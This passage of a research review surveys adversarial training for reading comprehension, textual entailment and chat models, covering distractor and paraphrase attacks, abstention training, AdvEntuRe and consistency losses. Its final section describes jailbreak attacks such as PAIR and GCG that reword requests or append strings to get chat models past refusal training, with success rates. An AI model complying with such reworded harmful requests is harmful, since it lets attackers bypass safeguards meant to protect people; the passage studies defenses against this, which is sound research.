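The gain therefore depends on knowing in advance that every question has an answer. A system that also has to handle unanswerable questions can't get this gain, because forcing the model to answer would make it wrong on every one of them.

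Tran and colleagues also designed an attack to make a model decline when it should answer. It adds a sentence to the passage that repeats the question's wording but negates an adjective. For a question about which choice is "typically left independent", the added sentence ends "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The passage still contains the right answer, but the attack lowered the F1 of the SQuAD 2.0 models by 57 to 61 points. The most common new error was declining to answer.

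They suggest that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and use only that sentence to decide whether the question has an answer. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't run the negation attack on models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so they can't tell how much of the weakness comes from training on unanswerable questions.

### The same question in different words

A model that responds to changes in the question might also respond to harmless rewording. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built two test sets for this opposite failure, over-sensitivity. In one example, replacing "was happening to" with "was going on with" in a question about subscriber numbers changes the model's answer from "flattened" to "growth".

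For the first test set, Gan and Ng trained a neural network to rewrite a question around a suggested word or phrase from a paraphrase database. Two crowdworkers rated each of 3,000 results, and a question could enter the test set only if both agreed that it meant the same as the original. This left 1,062 questions. The set measures ordinary sensitivity to wording, because Gan and Ng didn't select questions for their ability to fool a model.

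For the second, adversarial test set, Gan and Ng wrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. One passage says that *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that the series switched to high-definition filming in 2009. When Gan and Ng reworded "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model's answer changed from 2009 to 1963.

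To improve the models, Gan and Ng added 25,000 automatically reworded training questions with their original answers. They did this separately for each test. When training for the adversarial test, they used words from the passage as suggestions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test and model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Reworded questions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording, BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
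| Ordinary rewording, DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary rewording, BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial rewording, BERT | 89.3 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| Adversarial rewording, DrQA | 81.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| Adversarial rewording, BiDAF | 81.6 | 38.3 | 47.5 |

Ordinary rewording lowered the models' scores by only two to three points, and retraining recovered between a third and three-quarters of the loss. Adversarial rewording lowered scores far more, and no model came close to recovering fully. F1 on SQuAD's ordinary questions fell by at most 1.3 points after retraining.

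The adversarial results are imprecise because the set has only 56 questions. BERT's rise in exactly correct answers from 57.1% to 69.6% is a gain of seven questions, and DrQA's improvement is a gain of one. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a later method, which gains 1.0 F1 over BERT on the ordinary set and 4.2 on the adversarial one.

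The training data for the adversarial test also risked encouraging over-stability. Gan and Ng accepted reworded questions with lower similarity scores than they did for the ordinary test, and no person checked them. A question rewritten with words from the sentence around a wrong answer may now be about that sentence, but the model would still be trained to give the old answer.

### Testing both failures on Chinese search questions

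In *DuReaderrobust*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) argued that altered text rarely occurs in practice, and built tests of over-sensitivity and over-stability from questions and web pages on the Chinese search engine Baidu.

The over-sensitivity test replaced about 1,200 questions with retrieved paraphrases that crowdworkers had approved. When asked whether opaque or clear amber is more expensive, BERT correctly chose opaque, but it chose clear when asked which has the higher price.

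To test for over-stability, they looked for passages with a "trap", a phrase that shares many words with a question but contains the wrong answer. One passage says people used to think the string for tying rice dumplings came from hemp, but it actually comes from palm trees. When asked where the string comes from, BERT answered "hemp". This is over-stability in Jia and Liang's sense, since the question was not changed from an earlier one whose answer the model should have given up.

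| Model | F1, ordinary test | F1, over-sensitivity test | F1, over-stability test | Answers changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 80.9 | 69.3 | 38.4 | 22.7% |
| ERNIE 1.0 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 38.3 | 19.9% |
| RoBERTa Large | 84.2 | 75.2 | 47.0 | 16.4% |

The models look much worse at avoiding traps than at handling paraphrases, but Tang and colleagues filtered the traps more strictly. They kept a trap question only if it fooled a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa, and they applied a similar filter to only half of the paraphrases. BERT was not used in the selection and still scored 38.4 on the traps, so the filter doesn't fully explain the weakness. Neither test has a human score, though, so it is hard to tell how difficult the questions are for a careful reader.

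The questions are also less natural than the description suggests, because language experts wrote the ones for the over-stability test. As expected, paraphrases that changed more of the words changed more answers, and the smaller models scored lower when the trap shared more words with the question. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial training would help.

### Reworded questions and current models

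Rewording questions still affects large language models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it tested lost accuracy when the questions in six benchmarks were paraphrased. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that larger models are usually more consistent across paraphrases, though not fully consistent, and that fine-tuning can make small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

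Some of the accuracy that models lose on paraphrased questions may come from memorization rather than a failure to understand the paraphrase. A model that saw the original benchmark question during training can recall the answer from the familiar wording, and a paraphrase removes that cue. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) raises this possibility for two 7-billion-parameter models that lost accuracy on paraphrased science questions.

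Another possibility is that the paraphrase changed the meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, checked for this by asking clinicians to judge both versions of each case. When the researchers kept only cases where the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same, the language models' accuracy still fell, usually by nearly as much as before. The clinicians' accuracy changed by 0.9 percentage points on average and by at most 2.7. This is stronger evidence of over-sensitivity than a similarity score from software, because clinicians judged whether the right answer had changed.

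### Missing information and unanswerable questions

Yoon and colleagues' negated questions are the closest current counterpart to Welbl's attack. Other recent tests remove information instead of changing the question.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from a British linguistics competition. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. From each puzzle, they deleted the example whose loss would affect the most questions, counting a question as affected if it needed a word that appeared only in that example. In a puzzle about the ancient Indian language Pali, for instance, two questions need the word *hoti* ("is"), which appears in only one example. By this measure, the deletion made at least one question unanswerable in 46 of the puzzles.

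Three leading language models rarely declined to answer, although they had instructions to decline if they lacked information. But they often answered correctly, so this isn't clearly over-stability. The models may have seen the solutions in training, since the puzzles are public, and a solver can sometimes work out a missing word from related forms in the other examples.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares how often models decline when the right answer is available and when it isn't. Across eight models and 194 questions about Arctic science, removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by only 5.05 percentage points on average. With the answer available, some models never declined and one declined 63.0% of the time. A high rate of declining is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed the answer is missing.

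*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models that use software tools on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should complete one task and refuse the other. The models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should refuse, but they got both right in only 45.7% of pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5%. These are not reading tasks, but the paired score gives no credit to a model that always acts or always refuses.

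Training may be part of the problem. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards only correct answers. Declining to answer gets no reward, so a model does better by guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

The obvious remedy is to give a smaller reward $c$ for declining, but this can backfire. Suppose $c$ is 0.4 and the model solves a tenth of the problems it attempts. Always trying earns 0.1 on average and always declining earns 0.4, so the model learns to decline everything. Once it almost never tries, it has hardly any successes left to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximize

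$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_E$ that of a wrong one. The first term falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, which gives the model a strong incentive to keep solving problems.

On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious version gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% under standard training. Its share of correct answers was 3.1 percentage points lower. The standard model got at most 20.9% right, so this drop equals at least a seventh of the standard model's correct answers.

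But these problems all have answers, and the model only has to decline those it can't solve. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, in models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, detecting unanswerable questions requires a different signal from detecting wrong answers. A model that has learned to decline hard problems may therefore still answer an unanswerable question, such as what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to.

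## How is adversarial training applied to textual entailment?

In textual entailment, a rule can specify both how to edit a sentence and which of the three labels then applies. By contrast, when Welbl and colleagues swapped a name in a question, the only possible new label was "no answer".

Two papers used the logic of textual entailment labels in different ways. Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018), in *ADVENTURE*, added rule-generated examples with computed labels to the training data. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, penalized a model when its answers to related sentence pairs couldn't all be right, without creating new training labels.

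### Computing a label with a rule

Each rule consists of an edit and a label for the relation between the original sentence and the edited one. A word-hierarchy rule replaces a word with a more general one, such as changing "A man is driving the car" to "A man is driving the vehicle", and the label is entailment. A negation rule changes "A person is crossing" to "A person is not crossing", and the label is contradiction.

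These pairs are easy because the two sentences are nearly identical, so Kang and colleagues also apply the rules to pairs that already have a label. For example, the premise "A man is playing soccer" entails the hypothesis "A man is playing a game". Replacing "man" with "person" in the hypothesis preserves the entailment, while negating the hypothesis turns the pair into a contradiction. The same method can therefore produce training data against both over-sensitivity and over-stability.

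The computed label can be wrong. "Nobody is driving a car" doesn't entail "Nobody is driving a vehicle", because somebody may be driving a bus. The same error can occur when the replaced word is part of a condition. "Everyone who owns a car pays the tax" doesn't entail "Everyone who owns a vehicle pays the tax". *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) quotes Bill MacCartney's remark that constructions in which the hierarchy rule can fail are "surprisingly widespread". Kang and colleagues ignore the context of the word they replace and leave a more careful version to future work.

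Words with several senses cause errors too. In one example, a dirt bike rider "catches some air" going off a hill. The synonym rule changes this to "catches some atmosphere" and labels the pair as entailment.

### AdvEntuRe's generators

Kang and colleagues designed their system, AdvEntuRe, for tasks with only 5,000 to 10,000 training examples. It generates new sentences in several ways.

| Source | Edit | Label between old and new sentence |
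|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Replace a noun or verb with a synonym or a more general word | Entailment |
| WordNet | Replace a noun or verb with an antonym | Contradiction |
| PPDB, a paraphrase database | Replace a word with a paraphrase | Entailment |
| SICK, an older entailment dataset | Replace a phrase using one of 12,508 patterns from the dataset | The pattern's label |
| Hand-written rule | Add "not", with "do" or "did" where needed | Contradiction |
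| Neural generators | Write a new sentence | The label the generator was trained on |

A separate neural generator for each label is trained on pairs with that label to produce a hypothesis from a given premise. Unlike the rules, these generators can produce new kinds of sentences, but the sentences aren't guaranteed to fit the label. For example, given SNLI's premise about a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane, the entailment generator produced a hypothesis in which the horse "jumps over a rail", although the premise mentions no rail.

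When a rule edits the hypothesis of a labeled pair, AdvEntuRe looks up the new label in a composition table.

| Premise → old hypothesis | Edit label: entailment | Edit label: contradiction | Edit label: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Contradiction | Undefined | Undefined | Neutral |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

Two cells are undefined because the labels don't determine the answer. For example, "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is running", and "The man is running" entails both "The man is awake" and "The man is alive". But "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is awake" and entails "The man is alive".

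The table's neutral entries are usually right, but not always. For example, the premise "A person is sleeping" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping" are labeled neutral. Replacing "man" with "person" makes the hypothesis identical to the premise, so the correct label becomes entailment. The table still gives neutral, so even a sound edit can get the wrong label.

The rules can also edit the premise, but then the new label is always neutral or undefined. To keep neutral examples from dominating, AdvEntuRe samples the generated examples so that their labels have the same proportions as in the original data.

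### Training the generators against the classifier

The classifier in these experiments is the decomposable attention model (DAM), which compares each word of the hypothesis with each word of the premise. The full version of AdvEntuRe trains it as follows:

1. Train the classifier and the neural generators on the original data.
2. For each batch of original examples, generate new ones with the neural generators and with up to three randomly chosen rules per source and sentence. Keep at most one generated example per original example (on SNLI) or one per two originals (on SciTail, a smaller dataset about science questions).
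3. Update the classifier to reduce its loss on the original and generated examples together.
4. Update the neural generators to increase the classifier's loss, then move to the next batch.

This approach resembles the min-max objective but uses a trained network instead of a search. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which are usually used to produce a good generator, whereas the aim here is a good classifier. The rules have no parameters to train, so only the neural generators adapt.

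The generators receive crude feedback, the classifier's loss on the whole batch, which doesn't show which sentences were difficult. This feedback also rewards incorrect labels, since the classifier's loss is high when it predicts the right label for a mislabeled example.

### What AdvEntuRe improved

The table shows accuracy on SNLI's ordinary test set after training on different shares of its training data. The generators stay fixed in the second and third rows, and only the last row uses the alternating training.

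| Added examples | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.68 | 75.03 | 82.77 | 84.52 |
| Neural generators | 58.35 | 75.66 | 82.91 | 84.68 |
| Rules | 60.45 | 77.11 | 83.51 | 84.40 |
| Rules and neural generators, alternating | 59.33 | 76.03 | 83.02 | 83.25 |

The rules added 2.8 points when the model was trained on 1% of the data, but gave no gain when it was trained on all of it. A model trained on a large dataset apparently learns from it most of what the rules could add on that dataset's test set. Alternating training scored lower than the rules alone at every training set size, and with all the data it scored lower than training without either method.

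On SciTail, the rules raised accuracy by 4.7 points, from 74.3% to about 79.0%, even with the full training set. But that set has only about 23,500 examples, fewer than a tenth of SNLI's, so this gain also came with little training data. The neural generators helped more here than on SNLI, adding 9.2 points with 1% of SciTail (235 examples) and 2.6 with all of it.

Using more rules sometimes helped less. On a 10% sample of SciTail, the negation rule alone added 8.2 points, while all the rules together added 3.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so few examples judges entailment by word overlap. A negated sentence shares almost all its words with the original but doesn't follow from it, so judging by overlap gives the wrong answer.

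Some of these differences may be due to chance. On SNLI, the neural generators added 0.7 points with 1% of the data, 3.1 with 5% and 0.6 with 10%, and there is no obvious reason for the gain to peak at 5%.

Kang and colleagues also tested the negation rule on the 201 SNLI test examples that contain a word such as "not" or "never". Accuracy rose from 76.64% to 82.74%, a gain of 6.1 points or about 12 examples. Negation is rare in SNLI, so it is plausible that the rule supplies examples the training data lacks. However, the rule generates only contradiction and neutral examples, so the classifier could improve just by learning that "not" rules out entailment. That would be right for 159 of the 201 examples, but not for "Several women are playing volleyball", which entails "This doesn't look like soccer". Accuracy for each label would show whether this happened, but Kang and colleagues report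 only the total.

They also tested AdvEntuRe only on ordinary test data. The results show that generated examples help a model learn from little data, but not that the model withstands adversarial examples.

### The inconsistency loss

Minervini and Riedel start from rules that any correct set of labels should obey:

- Every sentence entails itself.
- If $a$ contradicts $b$, then $b$ contradicts $a$.
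- If $a$ entails $b$, then $b$ does not contradict $a$.
- If $a$ is neutral on $b$, then $b$ does not contradict $a$.
- If $a$ entails $b$ and $b$ entails $c$, then $a$ entails $c$.

The third and fourth rules follow from the second, because every pair has exactly one of the three labels. They still give the model separate penalties.

Each rule has the form "if the body holds, the head holds". The inconsistency loss measures how far the model's probability for the body exceeds its probability for the head:

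$$J_I = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\text{body}) - p(\text{head})\bigr)$$

Take the symmetry of contradiction and two sentences from Minervini and Riedel's examples, "A man is carrying something" and "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed". With the first sentence as the premise, DAM gave contradiction a probability of 0.93. With the order reversed, the probability was about 0.01. The loss is

$$J_I = \max(0,\; 0.93 - 0.01) = 0.92.$$

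Computing this loss doesn't require a label for the pair. But the loss would fall to zero whether the model raised the lower probability to 0.93 or lowered the higher one to 0.01. It would also be zero if both probabilities were 0.01, even if the sentences contradicted each other.

When the body has two parts, as in the last rule, its probability is the smaller of their two probabilities. In one example, DAM correctly predicted that a boy drinking from a fountain entails "A male is getting a drink of water" (0.96), but wrongly predicted that this sentence about a male entails "A man is getting a drink of water" (0.93). The body's probability was therefore 0.93. DAM correctly gave almost no probability to the conclusion that the boy is a man, so the loss was high. A high loss shows that at least one prediction is wrong but not which one, so training could remove the penalty by making the model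 wrongly accept the conclusion.

### Searching for inconsistent answers

The training objective combines the ordinary loss $J_D$ with the largest inconsistency that a search can find:

$$\min_{\Theta} \; J_D(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{S} J_I(S; \Theta)$$

Here $S$ is a set of sentences, $\Theta$ the model's parameters and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The search takes sentences from the training data or a language model and makes small edits, such as replacing a word, deleting a phrase or inserting a phrase from another sentence. It discards sentences that are too improbable under a language model, which removes some of the nonsense. In the example above, the search changed "pushing something" to "carrying something", and the loss rose from 0.01 to 0.92.

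Before adversarial training, the three models Minervini and Riedel tested were often inconsistent on SNLI's training sentences. When they predicted that one sentence contradicted another, they failed to predict a contradiction with the sentences swapped in 9.8% (ESIM), 16.7% (DAM) and 46.2% (cBiLSTM) of cases.

Minervini and Riedel built adversarial test sets from the SNLI test pairs on which a model was most inconsistent. They included each pair in both orders and labeled the reversed pair by hand. The table shows accuracy on the smallest sets, built from 100 selected pairs each, before and after adversarial training.

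| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | Pairs selected with cBiLSTM | Pairs selected with DAM | Pairs selected with ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81.0 → 81.1 | 64.0 → 66.7 | 51.5 → 92.5 | 56.3 → 85.4 | 47.9 → 74.0 |
| DAM | 86.3 → 86.4 | 73.3 → 73.5 | 81.5 → 93.0 | 47.4 → 83.3 | 55.7 → 71.4 |
| ESIM | 87.3 → 87.6 | 75.2 → 75.8 | 87.0 → 96.5 | 72.4 → 89.1 | 52.1 → 78.1 |

Accuracy improved greatly on the adversarial sets but hardly changed on ordinary data, except for cBiLSTM on MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset like SNLI with more varied sources. The 79.6% improvement that Minervini and Riedel highlight is relative, and corresponds to a 41-point rise in cBiLSTM's accuracy on its own adversarial set.

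The models also improved on pairs selected with other models, but those pairs break the same rules that the training enforces, so this is level 2 at most in the earlier table of unseen attacks. The test pairs also target the models as they were before retraining, and selecting new pairs against the retrained models would probably yield harder ones.

Much of the gain may come simply from extending contradiction labels to reversed pairs. If a training pair $(a, b)$ is labelled a contradiction, the ordinary loss teaches the model that label and the symmetry rule extends it to $(b, a)$. Adding the reversed pair to the training data with the same label, as AdvEntuRe might, could have a similar effect. Minervini and Riedel's main results don't include this comparison, so they can't show how much the search contributes.

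### Labels or consistency?

AdvEntuRe trains the model on a computed label for each new example. This gives the model more information than the inconsistency loss does, but it teaches an error when the label is false. The inconsistency loss can use unlabeled sentences, but it doesn't penalize wrong predictions that are consistent with each other.

The two methods also address different failures. AdvEntuRe targets over-sensitivity with synonyms, paraphrases and more general words, and over-stability with negations and antonyms. Kang and colleagues didn't measure the two failures separately, but later work on synonym and antonym attacks did. The symmetry rule mostly addresses over-sensitivity, because a contradiction should remain one when the sentences change places.

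The inconsistency loss does little to prevent over-stability. A model that answered "entailment" to every pair would satisfy all five rules, and only the ordinary loss on labeled data prevents this.

Training can combine additional generated examples with a penalty for inconsistent answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a question-answering method by Asai and Hajishirzi that does both, using symmetry and transitivity to generate the examples.

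### How robust are current models?

Large language models do well on ordinary entailment tests, but they don't always need the content of the sentences to do so. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from test pairs and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. Models that answered without first reasoning kept 36–72% of it on MNLI, but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on unaltered MNLI pairs and would still score over 70% without nouns.

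As with input reduction, this isn't over-stability in the strict sense, because many pairs without nouns have no correct label. But it suggests that MNLI's hypotheses contain clues to their labels. The best-known clue is negation, which is especially common in contradictions.

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new pairs, some in MNLI's style and some without its known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without clues. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes "not", the seven models tested kept less of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. Yet the models got 93–98% of the unaltered pairs without clues right, so they can draw the inference without a shortcut. These new pairs were fairly easy, and most had a label from only one volunteer.

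This finding also makes AdvEntuRe's negation rule look riskier, because many negated sentences labeled contradiction could strengthen the clue that models already overuse.

Logical consistency has improved less than one might expect. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that 49 of 495 contradictions language models identified between mathematical statements (9.9%) were not symmetric. This is about the same as ESIM's rate on SNLI, although the sentences are very different. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026), a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI obeyed the transitivity of entailment in 97.0% of sampled chains.

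Evidence about over-sensitivity to small edits is less direct. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores about as much as those of open models, but it tested general benchmarks, not entailment specifically. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced accuracy on SNLI and MNLI to about 2% or less within 20 queries, but the target was a BERT classifier, not a current large language model.

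### Does training on generated examples still help?

Language models can now write new training examples and check their labels. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 4 Scout to write hypotheses for SNLI premises and kept those that a small classifier, RoBERTa-base, got wrong. Three other language models then had to agree on the label. After several rounds of retraining, the classifier's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. Without the label check, accuracy still reached 91.7% and 70.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on it.

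These results need independent confirmation. Kazoom and colleagues report that their classifier, trained on SNLI, scored 75.0% on Adversarial NLI before any retraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured only 56.1% for a larger RoBERTa model trained on Adversarial NLI itself.

Generated data is less convincing as a fix for the word-overlap shortcut, where a model predicts entailment because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The HANS test set targets this shortcut with hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but often don't follow from it. Kang and colleagues give a similar example, in which their classifier predicted with 92.1% confidence that "The red box is in the blue box" entails "The blue box is in the red box".

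Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI and then on examples written by another copy of the model. They didn't filter the examples for quality or difficulty. When the first round of training was short, the generated examples raised accuracy on MultiNLI, sometimes as much as real ones did. On HANS, accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others, and real examples usually helped more or did less harm. When they chose generated examples in which word overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on HANS pairs where this shortcut fails dropped towards zero.

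Training on targeted edits can also make a model less accurate. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), training on a first set of generated edits to MNLI lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%. With six sets, accuracy rose to 62.3%. A method designed to remove a shortcut identified in advance reached 69.8%.

*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) groups a model's errors by type and uses these groups to choose which generated examples to add to the training data. It reports better robustness than with a fixed set of adversarial examples. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a negation benchmark of about 400,000 sentences, on which fine-tuning improved language models' results but did not fully solve the problem.

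## Does perturbing a model's internal vectors work as well as editing text?

Editing text can produce nonsense or leave an example with the wrong label. Perturbing a model's internal vectors avoids the search for words and takes far less computation. In reading comprehension, it improves scores on ordinary questions but gives only slight protection against distractors. In chat models that must refuse harmful requests, it protects well against some text attacks not used in training, but poorly against requests in completely new wording.

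### One step along the gradient

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the method from images to text. They join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at that point. The perturbation $\delta$ is a step of fixed length $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient:

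$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(s, y)$$

The model then trains on both $s$ and $s + \delta$, with the same label $y$.

Suppose the whole text had an embedding of just two numbers, (0.50, 0.20), and the gradient there was (3, 4). The gradient has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the perturbation is

$$\delta = 0.1 \cdot \left(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{4}{5}\right) = (0.06, 0.08),$$

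and the perturbed embedding is (0.56, 0.28). If the loss keeps rising at the same rate, it goes up by $3 \cdot 0.06 + 4 \cdot 0.08 = 0.5$, the most that any step of this length can achieve. A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient, such as (0.08, −0.06), wouldn't raise it at all.

This is why random noise is a poor substitute. The film reviews in one of Miyato and colleagues' datasets average 239 words, and the model represents each word with 256 numbers, so $s$ has about 61,000 numbers for an average review. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a random step typically changes the loss by only about 0.4% as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

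A model could make the perturbations harmless by learning embeddings so large that a step of length $\epsilon$ barely changes them. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average size.

### Why the result is not a word

A vocabulary has a finite number of words, each with one embedding, and nearly all of the space between the embeddings is empty. A small step from the embedding of "film" therefore lands near "film" but not on any other word. The perturbation formula also moves each occurrence of a word differently, so two occurrences of "film" in the same review get different vectors, which no text could produce.

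An attacker can type words but usually can't change a model's embeddings directly. Miyato and colleagues therefore say their method is only a form of regularization, not a defense. Regularization discourages a model from fitting accidental features of its training data.

Perturbing internal vectors works well for that purpose. On the film reviews, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, or about 295 fewer errors in 25,000 reviews. Random noise lowered it only to 7.20%. A variant called virtual adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's output and penalizes that change, so it doesn't need labels. Training this way with 50,000 additional unlabeled reviews lowered the error rate to 5.91%. On a set of very short reviews with few labels, however, the variant raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, apparently because the penalty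 outweighed the loss on labeled examples.

The training also changed the embeddings, moving "bad" from third to nineteenth among the nearest neighbors of "good". Wang and Bansal tried to fix the same confusion between antonyms with WordNet. Miyato and colleagues didn't test whether their model handled edited reviews any better.

### Reading comprehension

The first results in reading comprehension also concerned ordinary questions. In *A3Net*, Wang, Fu and colleagues perturbed both the embeddings and the hidden layers of a model that answers Chinese search questions. The share of correct answers rose from 75.46% to 77.01%, compared with 75.89% for random noise. Relative to the size of the vectors, the best perturbation for a deep layer was a quarter as large as the best one for the embeddings. One explanation they give is that deeper vectors represent the meaning of the text, so even a small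 change to them alters that meaning.

Two papers from the same group did test altered text, and they seem to disagree. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the method helps little against Jia and Liang's distractors. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard method improves F1 on the same tests by about 5 points, and that its own variant, PQAT, adds about one more.

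PQAT makes the perturbation a little more like replacing a word. When "rock" appears several times, the standard method shifts the vector for each occurrence differently. PQAT applies one shift to every occurrence in the passage and another to every occurrence in the question, because the two texts play different roles.

The table shows F1 before and after training in each paper. The percentages show how much of the gap to a perfect score the training closed.

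| Test | 2019, BERT Large | 2021, RoBERTa Base, standard method | 2021, RoBERTa Base, PQAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 91.4 → 92.4 (12%) | 91.5 → 92.1 (7%) | 91.5 → 92.3 (9%) |
| AddSent | 61.0 → 63.5 (6%) | 59.7 → 63.2 (9%) | 59.7 → 64.7 (12%) |
| AddOneSent | 71.1 → 72.5 (5%) | 68.8 → 72.6 (12%) | 68.8 → 73.6 (15%) |

Part of the disagreement comes from the 2021 paper's wording. According to its table, the standard method gained 3.5 and 3.8 points. The gain of about 5 points is PQAT's total gain, including its advantage over the standard method. The two papers' results for the standard method on AddSent therefore differ by only one point.

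The rest of the disagreement is about what to compare the gain with. In 2019 the training closed more of the gap on ordinary questions than on distractors, so Yang and colleagues attributed the better adversarial scores to a better model overall. In 2021 it closed more of the gap on distractors, which suggests some additional robustness.

Both models began at about the same level on ordinary questions, so their starting scores can't explain this difference. But the 2021 model had more pretraining, and its perturbations used two gradient steps instead of one. The 2019 model also received virtual adversarial training on unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time. The 2021 scores are averages over four training runs, while the 2019 scores seem to come from a single model, so chance may also account for a point or so.

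The protection is weak whichever paper one prefers. After standard training, both models scored 28.9 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions. Training on text that doesn't imitate AddSent helped only slightly more. Liu and colleagues' automatically generated distractors raised F1 on AddSent by 7.3 points for BERT Base and 6.0 for ERNIE 2.0, compared with 5.0 for PQAT.

Small perturbations don't prepare a model for distractors, presumably because a distractor adds a new sentence, while a perturbation slightly shifts the vectors of words that are already there. The small gain may come from better embeddings. In the 2019 paper, training with perturbations raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 0.9 points on the examples with the fewest rare words and by 2.2 points on those with the most. Embeddings of rare words are trained on fewer examples, so they have more room to improve.

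### Chat models that must refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get a model to comply by rewording the request. This is over-sensitivity, because the model should refuse however the request is worded.

Vector perturbations suit training a model to refuse harmful requests better than they suit reading comprehension. A perturbed question may no longer have a clear meaning, so it is uncertain whether the old answer is still right. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model should avoid giving a harmful response regardless of what prompted it. Refusal is therefore still the right output when a perturbed harmful request has no clear meaning.

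Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this approach in a method called CAT. For each harmful request $x$, the training data contain a refusal $y_{\text{safe}}$ and the beginning of a harmful answer $y_{\text{harm}}$. CAT first takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation that makes the harmful answer as probable as possible. It limits how far each word's embedding can move to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. It then updates the model to reduce

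$$L = -\log p(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x + \delta) + \log p(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x + \delta) - \log p(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the refusal more probable and the second makes the harmful answer less probable. The third is the ordinary loss on a harmless conversation $(x_u, y_u)$, which keeps the model from refusing everything. A second method, CAPO, replaces the third term with a comparison to the original model and needs no harmless conversations.

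R2D2, an earlier alternative, trains on text attacks. It needed 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. Over all of training, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes as CAT.

CAT's training included no text attacks, so every text attack is a kind it hasn't trained on. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to reword requests, succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. R2D2 had trained on GCG, a different attack that appends a string to the request. CAT, which takes less compute, therefore generalized better than training on real text, but the evidence is limited. The test had only 40 requests, so PAIR succeeded 4 times after CAT and 16 times after R2D2, and the two methods started from different versions of the underlying model. PAIR also still succeeded often against two of the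 other models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT.

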